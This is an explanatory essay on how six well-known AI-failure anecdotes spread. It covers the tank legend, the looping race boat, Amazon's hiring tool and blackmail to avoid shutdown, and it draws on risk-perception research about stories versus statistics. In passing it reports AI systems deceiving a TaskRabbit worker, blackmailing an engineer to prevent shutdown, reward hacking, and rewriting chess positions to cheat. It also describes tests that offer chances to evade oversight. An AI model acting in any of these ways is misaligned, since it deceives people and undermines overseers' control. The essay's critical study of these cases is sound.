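# How a few well-known anecdotes shaped public and policymaker understanding of AI misalignment

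## What these anecdotes are and how they could change beliefs about AI

AI misalignment is the pursuit, by an AI system, of something other than what its designers or users intended. Few people have watched it happen, so researchers, journalists and officials who explain it tend to reach for an anecdote: a short account of one AI failure, true or not, that supports a general point. Six of these come up more than most. In their popular form they run like this:

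- A neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) seemed to have learned to find tanks in photographs, and had in fact learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.
- A program that was learning to play a boat-racing video game never finished the race and drove in circles, hitting the same targets for points.
- Amazon built a tool to screen job applicants, and the tool marked down women.
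- GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, posed as a blind person so that a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit would solve a test that keeps bots off websites.
- A US Air Force drone killed its own operator in a simulation, because the operator kept calling off its strikes.
- A model made by the AI company Anthropic threatened to expose an engineer's affair in order to stop a planned shutdown.

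The popular version of an anecdote is not always accurate, partly because of how people pass these stories on. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour and found that researchers seldom document these episodes formally, instead sharing them as "informal cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes". Sixteen of the 26 were newly documented.

### Wrong objectives, wrong features, unfair outcomes

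The six stories are not all about the same fault. "Misalignment" is the broadest term, and people use it more or less loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, applies it to any propensity of an AI to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer for policymakers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, also applies it to a chatbot that advises someone to walk to the car wash to avoid traffic, though that looks more like a plain mistake. In the narrower sense, a misaligned system pursues the wrong thing. An everyday example is a chatbot that praises a cover letter when the user asked for frank criticism, because training rewarded answers that people liked. A system can be misaligned without being conscious or malicious.

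Specification gaming is one way misalignment can arise. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers. The teacher wanted the student to learn but rewarded correct answers. Researchers also call this reward hacking when the objective is a reward signal, a number that a program learns to maximise by trial and error. The fault lies in the objective as written, because the learning algorithm did its job. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an unexpected loophole is even a good sign for someone interested only in building better learning algorithms.

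A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. For example, a program trained to recognise cows from photographs in which they nearly always stand on grass can score well by detecting grass. A program that does this will keep scoring well on new photographs from the same source, but will fail when the cow is on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such features shortcuts and stresses that testing on more of the same data cannot expose them, because the cue still predicts the right answer there. In this example, the objective of naming the animal correctly was sound, and the problem was that the photographs let the program meet it by detecting grass.

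Algorithmic bias is systematically worse treatment of some groups of people by an automated system. A face-recognition door lock is biased in this sense if it opens reliably for most residents of a building but repeatedly fails to open for those from a minority group. The term describes the outcome, whatever the cause, so an investigator finds bias by comparing error rates or decisions across groups. Finding a spurious cue involves changing the background of a picture while leaving the cow in it unchanged, and finding specification gaming involves checking whether a high score achieved the purpose behind it. The repairs also differ, since a better-worded objective does not help a cow detector trained only on pictures of pastures.

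One system can have more than one of these faults. Geirhos and colleagues treat Amazon's hiring tool as a case of shortcut learning, since past human decisions had made gender a strong predictor and the model could infer it from clues such as the names of women's colleges. Amazon presumably wanted good employees, so on the broad definition the tool was also misaligned. Geirhos and colleagues add that only some unfairness comes from shortcut learning. Another shortcut they list is performing well on the majority group while making many errors on everyone else. They also count reward hacking as a shortcut, citing a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. This grouping makes sense for engineers looking for a common cause, but it hides differences that matter to someone trying to work out what a story warns of. For example, evidence that a screening tool disadvantaged women is weak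 evidence about whether a language model would resist shutdown.

### Four questions to ask of a story

How much an anecdote should change beliefs about AI depends on whether the event happened, how much of it the testers arranged, how often it happened, and what it shows about other systems.

Even a well-known anecdote may describe something that never happened. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that this is probably true of the tank episode. True stories also change as people retell them. Researchers who write about spurious cues often mention Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to understand human questions but was responding to the people around him. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, says that Hans relied on the questioners' facial expressions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of AI safety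 research by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that the cue was the trainer's exhaled breath. The horse existed and the lesson is the same either way, but a detail has changed. A log, a published write-up or the testimony of someone who was there would normally settle such questions, and Dharna and colleagues got most of their accounts directly from the scientists involved.

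Whether someone arranged the situation matters most for recent stories. The blackmail story is an example of elicited behaviour, meaning behaviour that appeared in a test designed to bring it out rather than in ordinary use. According to CSIS, researchers usually give a model a goal, along with tools or sensitive information, then add competing instructions, a threat of shutdown or an opportunity to evade oversight, and see whether the model keeps to its limits. Researchers can learn from such tests how a model behaves under those conditions, but not how often to expect that behaviour in ordinary use, just as engineers learn from crash tests what a car does in a collision, but not how many collisions to expect on the road.

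Summerfield and colleagues also worry that a menacing cover story can make ordinary model behavior seem dangerous. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert but also told it that another was better, it might waver between the two, and nobody would see that as a danger to humanity. When the conflict is between finishing a task and shutting down, similar wavering looks like an attempt to avoid shutdown. An experiment could test whether the two cases are equivalent, and Summerfield and colleagues would like to see more experiments with that kind of control.

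Some laboratory stories involve behaviour that researchers did not set out to elicit. Dharna and colleagues mostly leave out highly staged tests and keep cases in which the surprise came while researchers were pursuing something else. The boat race would qualify, because the experiment that OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes was not designed to make a boat go in circles. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the timing of the boat case as "post-deployment", which can mislead because the boat existed only in a video game.

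A vivid anecdote doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. Summerfield and colleagues discuss tests in which language models played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. "An AI cheated at chess" describes both OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek's R1, which did so in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances. As a caution, they cite attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and the episode became famous. Enthusiasm collapsed only after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee and its trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting the animal without knowing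 it.

Summerfield and colleagues address the objection that one instance is enough for someone concerned with worst cases. One instance does refute the claim that such a thing cannot happen, but their answer, that more evidence is needed, seems right for any stronger claim. A tennis player who calls a good serve out may be a cheat or may have misjudged one ball, and finding out which requires seeing more of the player's calls.

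What a story shows about other systems depends on why the behaviour occurred. Summerfield and colleagues separate capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. A model that produces blackmail inside a fictional company has demonstrated the capability, but how it would behave elsewhere remains an open question. The reasoning behind a story may apply more widely than the story itself. A program steering a boat in a 2016 experiment works very differently from a language model that reads a company's email. But Krakovna and colleagues argue that designers tend to find it difficult to specify exactly what they want, and that getting the specification right can matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong learner may find a loophole that a weak one would miss. If that is correct, it applies to both systems, but it needs many cases to support it, and the boat alone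 can only illustrate it.

### Repetition, belief and policy

A story might pass all four tests and still have changed nothing. The claims that a story recurs, that it changes what readers believe, and that it changes policy are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

Counting appearances is enough to measure how often an anecdote recurs. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), published nearly nine years after OpenAI's original post, builds a classroom exercise around the boat race, with discussion questions about self-driving cars and robots. This is good evidence that the anecdote has lasted. A proper count would also have to include all the textbooks, articles and speeches that explain misalignment without the boat, and it still wouldn't show what the students thought afterwards.

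Testing whether a story changes beliefs requires a randomised experiment. The researcher randomly assigns readers to an explanation of misalignment that includes the story or to the same explanation without it, then asks both groups identical questions. Random assignment makes the comparison fair. A survey might well find more worry among people who know the blackmail story, but that could be because worried people read more about AI.

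Choosing reading material to test the effect of a single anecdote is hard. The materials for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) include a "doomsday packet", which combines a text on catastrophic AI risks with a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google. Comprehension questions check that readers took in the details, including what happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting offensive tweets within a day of its release in 2016. Such a packet can help test whether alarming material as a whole changes opinion, but it can't isolate the effect of the Tay story because participants read everything together.

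Researchers also have to choose which belief to measure. Perceived likelihood is how probable a person thinks a harm is. Perceived type of risk is which kind of harm the person expects, such as discrimination, an accident, misuse by criminals or loss of control of the system. The AI Incident Database sorts harms by type into seven domains, with discrimination in one, malicious use in another, and the boat race in a third that covers safety, failures and limitations. Suppose two people both put the chance of serious harm from AI at one in ten, but one has just heard about the hiring tool and expects unfair rejections, while the other has heard about the blackmail and expects AI systems to act against their owners. A survey question about likelihood alone would show no difference between them, even though they might want quite different laws.

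Asking about each risk separately avoids this problem. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes public concern as covering both harms that people have already observed, such as loss of privacy and unfair outcomes, and harms that they have not, such as rogue AI. In some of the earlier work it reviews, people judged the likelihood of separate risks. Severity is a further complication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a person can, without contradiction, think a rogue system very unlikely and still rank it as the greatest risk. A story could make such an outcome seem worse without making it seem more likely.

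An anecdote can appear in a policy document without changing policy. The same report, written for policymakers, illustrates misalignment with one user's account of a chatbot that wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". But the report also says it does not intend to prescribe what should be done, and the example may not have affected any decision. Evidence of influence would be a legal provision that addresses the problem in the story, drafts from before and after the story spread, or participants who can explain what it changed. Timing matters too, because a legislator may choose a bill first and look for a memorable example afterwards. A story could also change a law by persuading a few officials, even if it had no effect on public opinion.

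## The tank detector, a teaching story without a source

In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each set, and test it on the rest. It gets every one right. The Pentagon then tries it on its own photographs, and it does no better than guessing. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

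These details come from a 2008 telling by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who warned that the parable "might or might not be fact". His version is one of about two dozen that Gwern Branwen collected in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.

### How a network can pass its test with the wrong rule

A network could get full marks on photographs it had never seen without having learned to recognise tanks. Holding back half the pictures for testing does expose one fault, overfitting, in which a network memorises its 100 training photographs one by one and then fails on the other 100.

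A test on held-out photographs can't catch a spurious cue that is present in the whole set. When researchers take all 200 photographs first and split them afterwards, both halves contain the same link between tanks and cloudy weather, so a network that has learned "dark picture means tank" will score 100% on the second half, just as a network that has learned the shape of a tank would.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a simple network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could be used to sort those pictures: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the shapes were moved. It had learned to use position,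 and nothing in the training pictures showed that its designers cared about shape. An equivalent test for a tank detector would use pictures of tanks in sunshine and empty forest under cloud.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained a program to sort online newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on posts held back from training, but only 57.3% on 1,638 web pages about the same subjects, where guessing would get about 50%. The posts contained header information and authors' names that gave away the subject, and the web pages did not. A second version, trained on posts without many of those clues, scored lower on the held-back posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by the score on held-back posts would have picked the program that did worse on the web pages. Ribeiro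 and colleagues add that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not work elsewhere.

### Where the versions lead

The earliest full printed version that Branwen found is in Dreyfus and Dreyfus's *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher and a well-known critic of AI. The article introduces the episode as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is research on neural networks) and gives no source. It uses the story to support the claim that a network must resemble a human brain in structure and upbringing to generalise as people do. Hubert Dreyfus also told the story in a book that year, in nearly the same words. Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that the book leaves out "the legend of".

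Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave another version of the tank story in a 2011 video. In his version, someone had developed two rolls of film differently, and a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, was measuring the total light in each picture. Just before this, he told a similar story about a friend in Italy whose perceptron could distinguish chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to tell the two groups apart, and his friend checked and agreed. Minsky witnessed the events of the chorale story himself, but he attributed the tank story only to "one of our research institutions", with no name or date.

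The best lead on the story's origin is a 2013 email to Yudkowsky from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said that it came from him. Fredkin wrote that he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. At the end of the talk, he said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, but he didn't mention anyone checking this.

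Branwen thinks the talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall at the company Philco-Ford, who tried to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The project's image processing also removed overall brightness, so the system is unlikely to have relied on the weather. In Branwen's reconstruction, people who heard Fredkin's question repeated it as a finding, secrecy kept Kanal from publishing anything that would have corrected them, and later tellers invented an ending. This is plausible, but Fredkin was writing fifty years later and did not name the speaker, and no evidence places him at a talk by Kanal or Randall.

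The versions have little in common except the ending. Branwen's collection includes a 2002 lecture at Rice University, a 2012 beginner's guide to AI by Blay Whitby, and a 2017 *New York Times* article in which the MIT professor Tomaso Poggio used the story to comment on a program that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs.

| Version | What the network had to tell apart | What it had learned | How the failure came out |
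|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Sun (tanks) or cloud (no tanks) | The researchers took more pictures |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks, for Desert Storm | Flattering photos or blurry spy photos | Robot tanks fired at everything or nothing |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Forest with and without tanks | Cloud (tanks) or sun (no tanks) | The Pentagon ran its own tests |
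| Minsky, 2011 | Forest with and without tanks | Differences in film development | Someone noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | Scenes with and without tanks | Morning or afternoon shadows | It detected a tank hidden completely behind a dune |
| Poggio, 2017 | American and Russian tanks | Sun (American) or cloud (Russian) | Analysts worked it out later |

True stories also change in the telling, as the story of Clever Hans did, so the variation alone doesn't prove that this one is false. But Hans was a real horse, while each chain of citations for the tank story ends at another retelling, often Dreyfus's. Kaufman gives two more reasons for doubt: the story lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts, and nobody who worked on the project has come forward to correct the record. The closest thing to a firsthand account in the comments on his post is a reader's mention of a PhD supervisor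 who "sounded like he had some more direct knowledge".

Some of the changes also alter the lesson. In a few versions, the network fails on the first new photographs it is given, which could be overfitting, a fault that an ordinary test catches. Other versions leave out the doubt about whether the story is true. *The Future of Neural Networks* (2012) presents the episode as a real Pentagon project and as an example of how overconfidence leads to costly mistakes.

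The story also has an entry in the AI Incident Database. *Image Classification of Battle Tanks* calls it "potentially apocryphal", yet lists the US government as the alleged developer of the system and as the party it harmed. The incident date, 20 September 2011, is also the date of an online comment that called the story "probably apocryphal". The three reports attached to the entry include Branwen's sceptical essay and a note in which the AI Incident Database (2022) named the entry as a candidate for removal from its list of incidents. An automated classifier has filed the entry under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", although the network in the story only mistook clouds for tanks. Anyone counting incidents by category would therefore include it among cases of AI acting against human goals.

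### The wolf and the husky

A newer story has the same plot, but it has a published source. A program learns to tell wolves from huskies and seems to do well, but it turns out to be detecting snow. The story comes from the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues that also reported the newsgroup result. They produced the failure on purpose, writing, "We trained this bad classifier intentionally".

The 2016 paper "Why Should I Trust You?" introduced LIME, a method for showing which parts of an input led to a program's answer. One of its experiments used a program trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the program answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. In the experiment, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course first saw ten of the program's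 answers, eight of them right. The two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without it. Ten of the students trusted the program, and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. After all 27 saw LIME's explanations of the same ten answers, three trusted the program and 25 mentioned the snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from a second look. It tested whether people can detect a bad classifier. It can't show how often classifiers go bad by accident, because the researchers made this one bad on purpose.

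Retellings tend to lose that point. Aveni's *Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a company's blog post, says that researchers built the model, found it accurate, and discovered the problem when they looked closer. It also puts the snow behind the huskies, as does FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Explainable AI* (2025), a worksheet for schools, which places the wolves in the woods. AIwire (2020) keeps the numbers of photographs but uses the case to illustrate accidental quirks of data collection. The flaw is also presented as an accident in a University of California, Irvine, write-up of a talk by Sameer Singh, one of Ribeiro's co-authors, which describes a student's classifier that "seemed to work—at first".

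Researchers at PNNL (2021), a US national laboratory, also cited the example when explaining why a network for national-security work must pick out the signal and ignore the background. The advice is sound, but the newsgroup program would have supported it better because nobody planted its fault.

### Whether a false story can teach a true point

Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story, even as a useful fiction, because discussion of AI risk already relies too much on fiction and a myth can't show how common or serious the fault is. The story also doesn't help people who build tools such as LIME, who need real failures for testing. Branwen also worries that it encourages complacency by making neural networks look like toys whose mistakes are funny and easy to spot.

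Modern image programs usually learn from large, varied sets of pictures, and engineers routinely adjust or randomise brightness during training, so a network today would be less likely to rely on the weather to identify tanks. Henderson and Rothe's *Picasso* (2017), which presents a tool for seeing what an image network responds to, repeats the tank story with a warning that it may be apocryphal and then examines a real network. According to Branwen, covering the treads in a picture of a tank affected that network's answer, while covering the sky had little effect.

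Branwen's larger objection is that the story draws attention to the wrong problem. Better data can fix reliance on a spurious cue, and a system in use will keep encountering examples that expose it, but no amount of data will fix a badly chosen objective like the one in the boat race.

Fraser (1998) had already taken the opposite view, writing that the tank story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates a real problem so well. Fraser is right that the problem is real, and some of the best evidence comes from medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well pneumonia detectors work at hospitals they were not trained on. Geirhos and colleagues summarise the result as surprisingly low performance at new hospitals.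 The network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, knowing the hospital let it guess fairly well whether a patient had pneumonia.

The same thing happened with COVID-19. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports models that did well on held-back X-rays from the sources they were trained on but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. Models trained on data from a single region had the same trouble, though the researchers had expected such data to be safer. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones. They suggest that networks can pick up differences in X-ray machines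 or patient positioning.

These studies count against Branwen's suggestion that the fault is not especially common or serious, at least in medical imaging. They also support the complaint that the tank story exaggerates, since losing half of a program's predictive performance is bad but less severe than the drop to pure chance that the Pentagon supposedly saw. Some cues are hard to classify. One skin-cancer program was more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure the growths that worry them. The ruler may remain a useful clue in clinics where doctors keep measuring, and mislead elsewhere.

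It is fine to use a made-up case to show how a fault could arise, as the stars and moons example does, if it isn't presented as history. But caveats get lost when people retell these stories. The word "legend" was in Dreyfus's article but not in his book, and "intentionally" dropped out of the wolves and huskies story. Correcting listeners later may not be enough, because false information can keep shaping people's reasoning after a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Since documented failures are available, there is little reason to risk misleading people with an invented one.

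Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has described a similar mistake in a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The program did surprisingly well, but a map of what it was responding to showed that it was relying on the bubbles, not the insects. Dietterich called this "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". He evidently knew the tank story but made the same mistake. He advises randomising the order of the photographs, even when researchers don't know what might go wrong.

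## What research on examples and stories predicts about risk judgements

The tank story did not prevent Dietterich from making the mistake it describes, but a cautionary tale that fails in this way may still change how likely or how serious a danger seems. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied this effect since the 1970s, using lists of names and material about causes of death, carjackings, failing farms and vaccines.

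### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

Someone guessing how many people die of asthma each year probably doesn't know the figure, so they may judge by how easily cases they have heard about come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things tend to be easier to recall, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes a case memorable.

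In one of their ten studies, participants listened to a recording of 39 names. Some recordings had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. In the others, the sexes were swapped. Of the 99 people who then judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other participants wrote down as many names as they could, and on average they remembered about 12 of the 19 famous names and 8 of the 20 others.

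No nuclear war has ever started with a computer fault, so nobody can judge how likely one is by counting past cases. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge such events by trying to imagine how they could happen, and that one compelling scenario can make the event seem probable. They thought many people would have felt this after watching a film in which a malfunction starts a nuclear war. None of the paper's ten studies tested this idea, but it is the part of the paper closest to AI misalignment, where most people have no cases to recall and an anecdote gives them a scenario.

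The same shortcut can make people too calm. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study of flood plains by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that managers seemed to treat recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about. Similarly, someone who pictures AI failure as a boat going round in circles may find it hard to imagine anything worse.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, pairs of causes of death and asked which killed more people in the United States. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Most of the students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

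The participants had some knowledge of the risks, since they could generally pick the more common of two causes of death when it was at least twice as common as the other. Lichtenstein and colleagues traced the errors partly to how often people hear about each cause and how easily they can remember or imagine it. In a final experiment, the researchers told participants about these biases and instructed them to avoid them, but the participants could not. This suggests that warning people that vivid stories mislead may not undo the effect of a vivid AI story.

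### Dread, the unknown, and accidents as signals

People judge how serious a danger is by more than the number of deaths it causes. Paul Slovic, who also worked on the causes-of-death study, asked people to rate hazards on many qualities and found that most of the ratings fell along two dimensions, dread and unknown risk. Hazards high in dread seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom they harm. Those high in unknown risk seem new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects.

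In Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, a group of students and a group of League of Women Voters members each ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year. The students and League members gave more weight to qualities that a count of past deaths leaves out, such as the potential for catastrophe. They were arguably answering a different question from the experts, and not obviously a worse one.

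A single event can change where a technology falls on these dimensions, though not always in the expected direction. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared surveys from just before and just after the reactor accident. Respondents after the accident dreaded nuclear power more, but they also felt that its risks were better understood and rated them as less severe. The sample was small, so these results, especially the last, may not replicate. They are still a reason to measure these reactions separately, since an alarming event may not raise all of them.

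In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why a physically minor accident can have large effects on society. Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. But the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation, reduced reactor operation worldwide and more public opposition to nuclear power.

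According to Kasperson and colleagues, people read some events as signals about a whole technology. A train crash can kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because trains are familiar and one crash reveals little new about them. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause far more alarm if people conclude that nobody properly understands or controls the technology, and that something worse may follow. Scientists, journalists, campaigners and friends strengthen or weaken the signal as they pass it on. Heavy coverage, public disputes between experts and dramatic presentation tend to strengthen it. Kasperson and colleagues also describe risks that get less attention than they deserve, such as smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt.

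The framework describes the AI anecdotes well. The boat race hurt nobody, and people retell it because of what it seems to reveal about other systems. But the framework can describe almost any public reaction, strong or weak, after the fact. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which events cause controversy.

Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, had people read invented news stories about an environmental risk. In the first two of their three experiments, readers rated the risk higher when the story described public meetings full of distrust and controversy, even though the information about the risk was the same. If people judge AI risks similarly, a company's evasive response to a failure could worry them as much as the failure does.

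### Examples that contradict the figures

News reports about a social problem often open with one person who has it. Communication researchers use the term "exemplar" for a single case that illustrates a wider issue. A careful reporter also gives the base rate, which is how often something happens among all the cases where it could have. Even an accurate base rate may not keep an unusual exemplar from misleading readers.

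Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann tested this in *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994). They wrote several versions of a magazine report on carjacking. The cases varied over four levels, from close to typical to extremely untypical, and the general figures were either precise or imprecise. Some readers answered questions immediately and others after a delay.

Readers of the most extreme version considered carjacking a more serious national problem than readers of any other version did. Precise figures did not weaken this effect, and it lasted through the delay. Readers who had seen examples of victims dying also grossly overestimated how often carjackings end in death. They found the report more upsetting than other readers did, but did not rate it significantly less accurate. Their answers do not suggest that they noticed how unusual the cases were.

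A second experiment, *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996), used a report on American family farms, a minority of which were failing. One version described only failing farms, another described failing and successful farms in their true proportions, and a third used a blend of the two approaches. Readers who saw only failing farms gave the least accurate estimates of how many were failing, and those who saw the true proportions gave the most accurate. Every version also included general information that could have corrected the error. The differences persisted among other readers who were questioned one or two weeks later.

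Most explanations of misalignment resemble the version with only failing farms. They describe the network that supposedly learned the weather and leave out the networks that learned what their designers wanted. For AI, unlike for the farms, there is usually no agreed figure for how often systems fail in this way, so readers would have trouble checking the story against a base rate.

Later experiments suggest that exemplars most clearly affect this sort of judgement, where people estimate how common something is or what the public thinks. Their effects on readers' own opinions are less certain. The overall effect also looks less robust when analysts account for many of the measurements coming from the same studies.

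### Stories against statistics

Several meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments, seem to conflict on how well stories persuade. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found that stories move people's beliefs towards their message, with an average correlation of 0.17 across 37 studies. The figures were similar for attitudes (0.19, 40 studies) and intentions (0.17, 28 studies). For actual behaviour the correlation was 0.23, but from only five studies.

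By contrast, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs and colleagues, 2015) found that statistics influence beliefs and attitudes more than stories do, but influence intentions less. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) found that, across 14 studies, stories changed attitudes and intentions more than other kinds of message did, but were no better or worse at changing beliefs.

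The teams disagree partly because they compared stories with different things. As Oschatz and Marker point out, Braddock and Dillard included experiments in which the comparison group read nothing or something unrelated. Zebregs and colleagues compared stories with statistics. A story can change beliefs but still change them less than a good statistic would.

The effects are also modest. With a correlation of 0.17, a randomly chosen person who had read the story would be closer to its view than a randomly chosen person who had not about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. Effects of this size are ordinary for the field. *Sixty years of quantitative communication research summarized*, which covers 149 meta-analyses, reports an average correlation of 0.21.

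Bigsby and Bigman looked specifically at exemplars in a 2019 meta-analysis of 26 studies with 5,480 participants. Messages with exemplars persuaded people more than messages with base rates or without exemplars, with an average effect of 0.26. The online abstract is missing the symbol that identifies the measure, which makes the number harder to interpret. If it is a difference in standard deviations, the 60% in the last comparison would be about 57% here. If it is a correlation, it would be about 65%. Neither effect is large enough to show that one good example outweighs everything else a person knows.

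Results also depend on what researchers measure. In *The narrative bias revisited*, Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015) showed this in an experiment with 277 students at a German university. The students read about an invented disease and a vaccine against it. A statistic and chart gave the chance of side effects as either 5% or 40%. The students then read 20 short reports from an imaginary online forum, of which either one or eight described side effects, so the reports agreed with the statistic for some students and contradicted it for others.

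Students who first gave the probability of side effects as a percentage mostly followed the statistic. Its influence on their answers was 0.81 on a standardised scale, against 0.15 for the reports. Students who first marked how risky the vaccination was on a line without numbers were influenced more by the reports (0.43) than by the statistic (0.29). Answers on this line were also the best predictor of whether students would want the vaccine.

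It seems that people can know a rate, repeat it correctly and still feel a level of risk that depends more on the stories. That would explain much of what Zebregs and colleagues found, if questions about beliefs work like the percentage question and intentions depend more on felt risk. It also fits *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025), a meta-analysis in which stories about environmental problems increased both perceived risk and the intention to act. But stories affected numerical estimates in the carjacking and farm experiments, so asking for a percentage doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. The results probably differ partly because Betsch and colleagues made their statistic very hard to miss.

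In the same experiments, reports of side effects raised felt risk more than reports of uneventful vaccinations lowered it. In the second experiment, changing the number of reports made no difference as long as the proportion describing side effects stayed the same. If that applies to AI, a sixth alarming story may add little to the first five, because nearly all the stories people hear are already about failures. Stories of systems that worked as intended would change the proportion, though they would probably reassure people less than the failures had worried them. However, the groups in the first experiment had only 22 to 27 students each, and reading 20 brief forum posts differs from reading one dramatic news story.

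Findings also disagree because the stories studied are about different subjects. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, a meta-analysis of 61 papers, Itani, Saini and colleagues (2020) found that anecdotes persuade better than statistics when people are emotionally engaged, for example because the threat is severe, concerns their health or affects them personally. Statistics persuade better when the threat is mild or affects someone else. Anecdotes would therefore appear more persuasive in a meta-analysis with many studies of frightening diseases than in one about household recycling.

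There is reasonable evidence that the effects last. Oschatz and Marker found that stories still influenced attitudes, intentions and behaviour more than other messages did at later follow-ups. They also found support for a common explanation, that people absorbed in a story argue with it less. This would help a story with characters and a plot, such as the blackmail of an engineer, more than it would help the boat race, which has no victim and not much of an ending.

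### How little one failure shows about a rate

This research describes how people actually react to a striking case. How much that case should change their estimate of a base rate depends on how many chances there were for such a case to occur.

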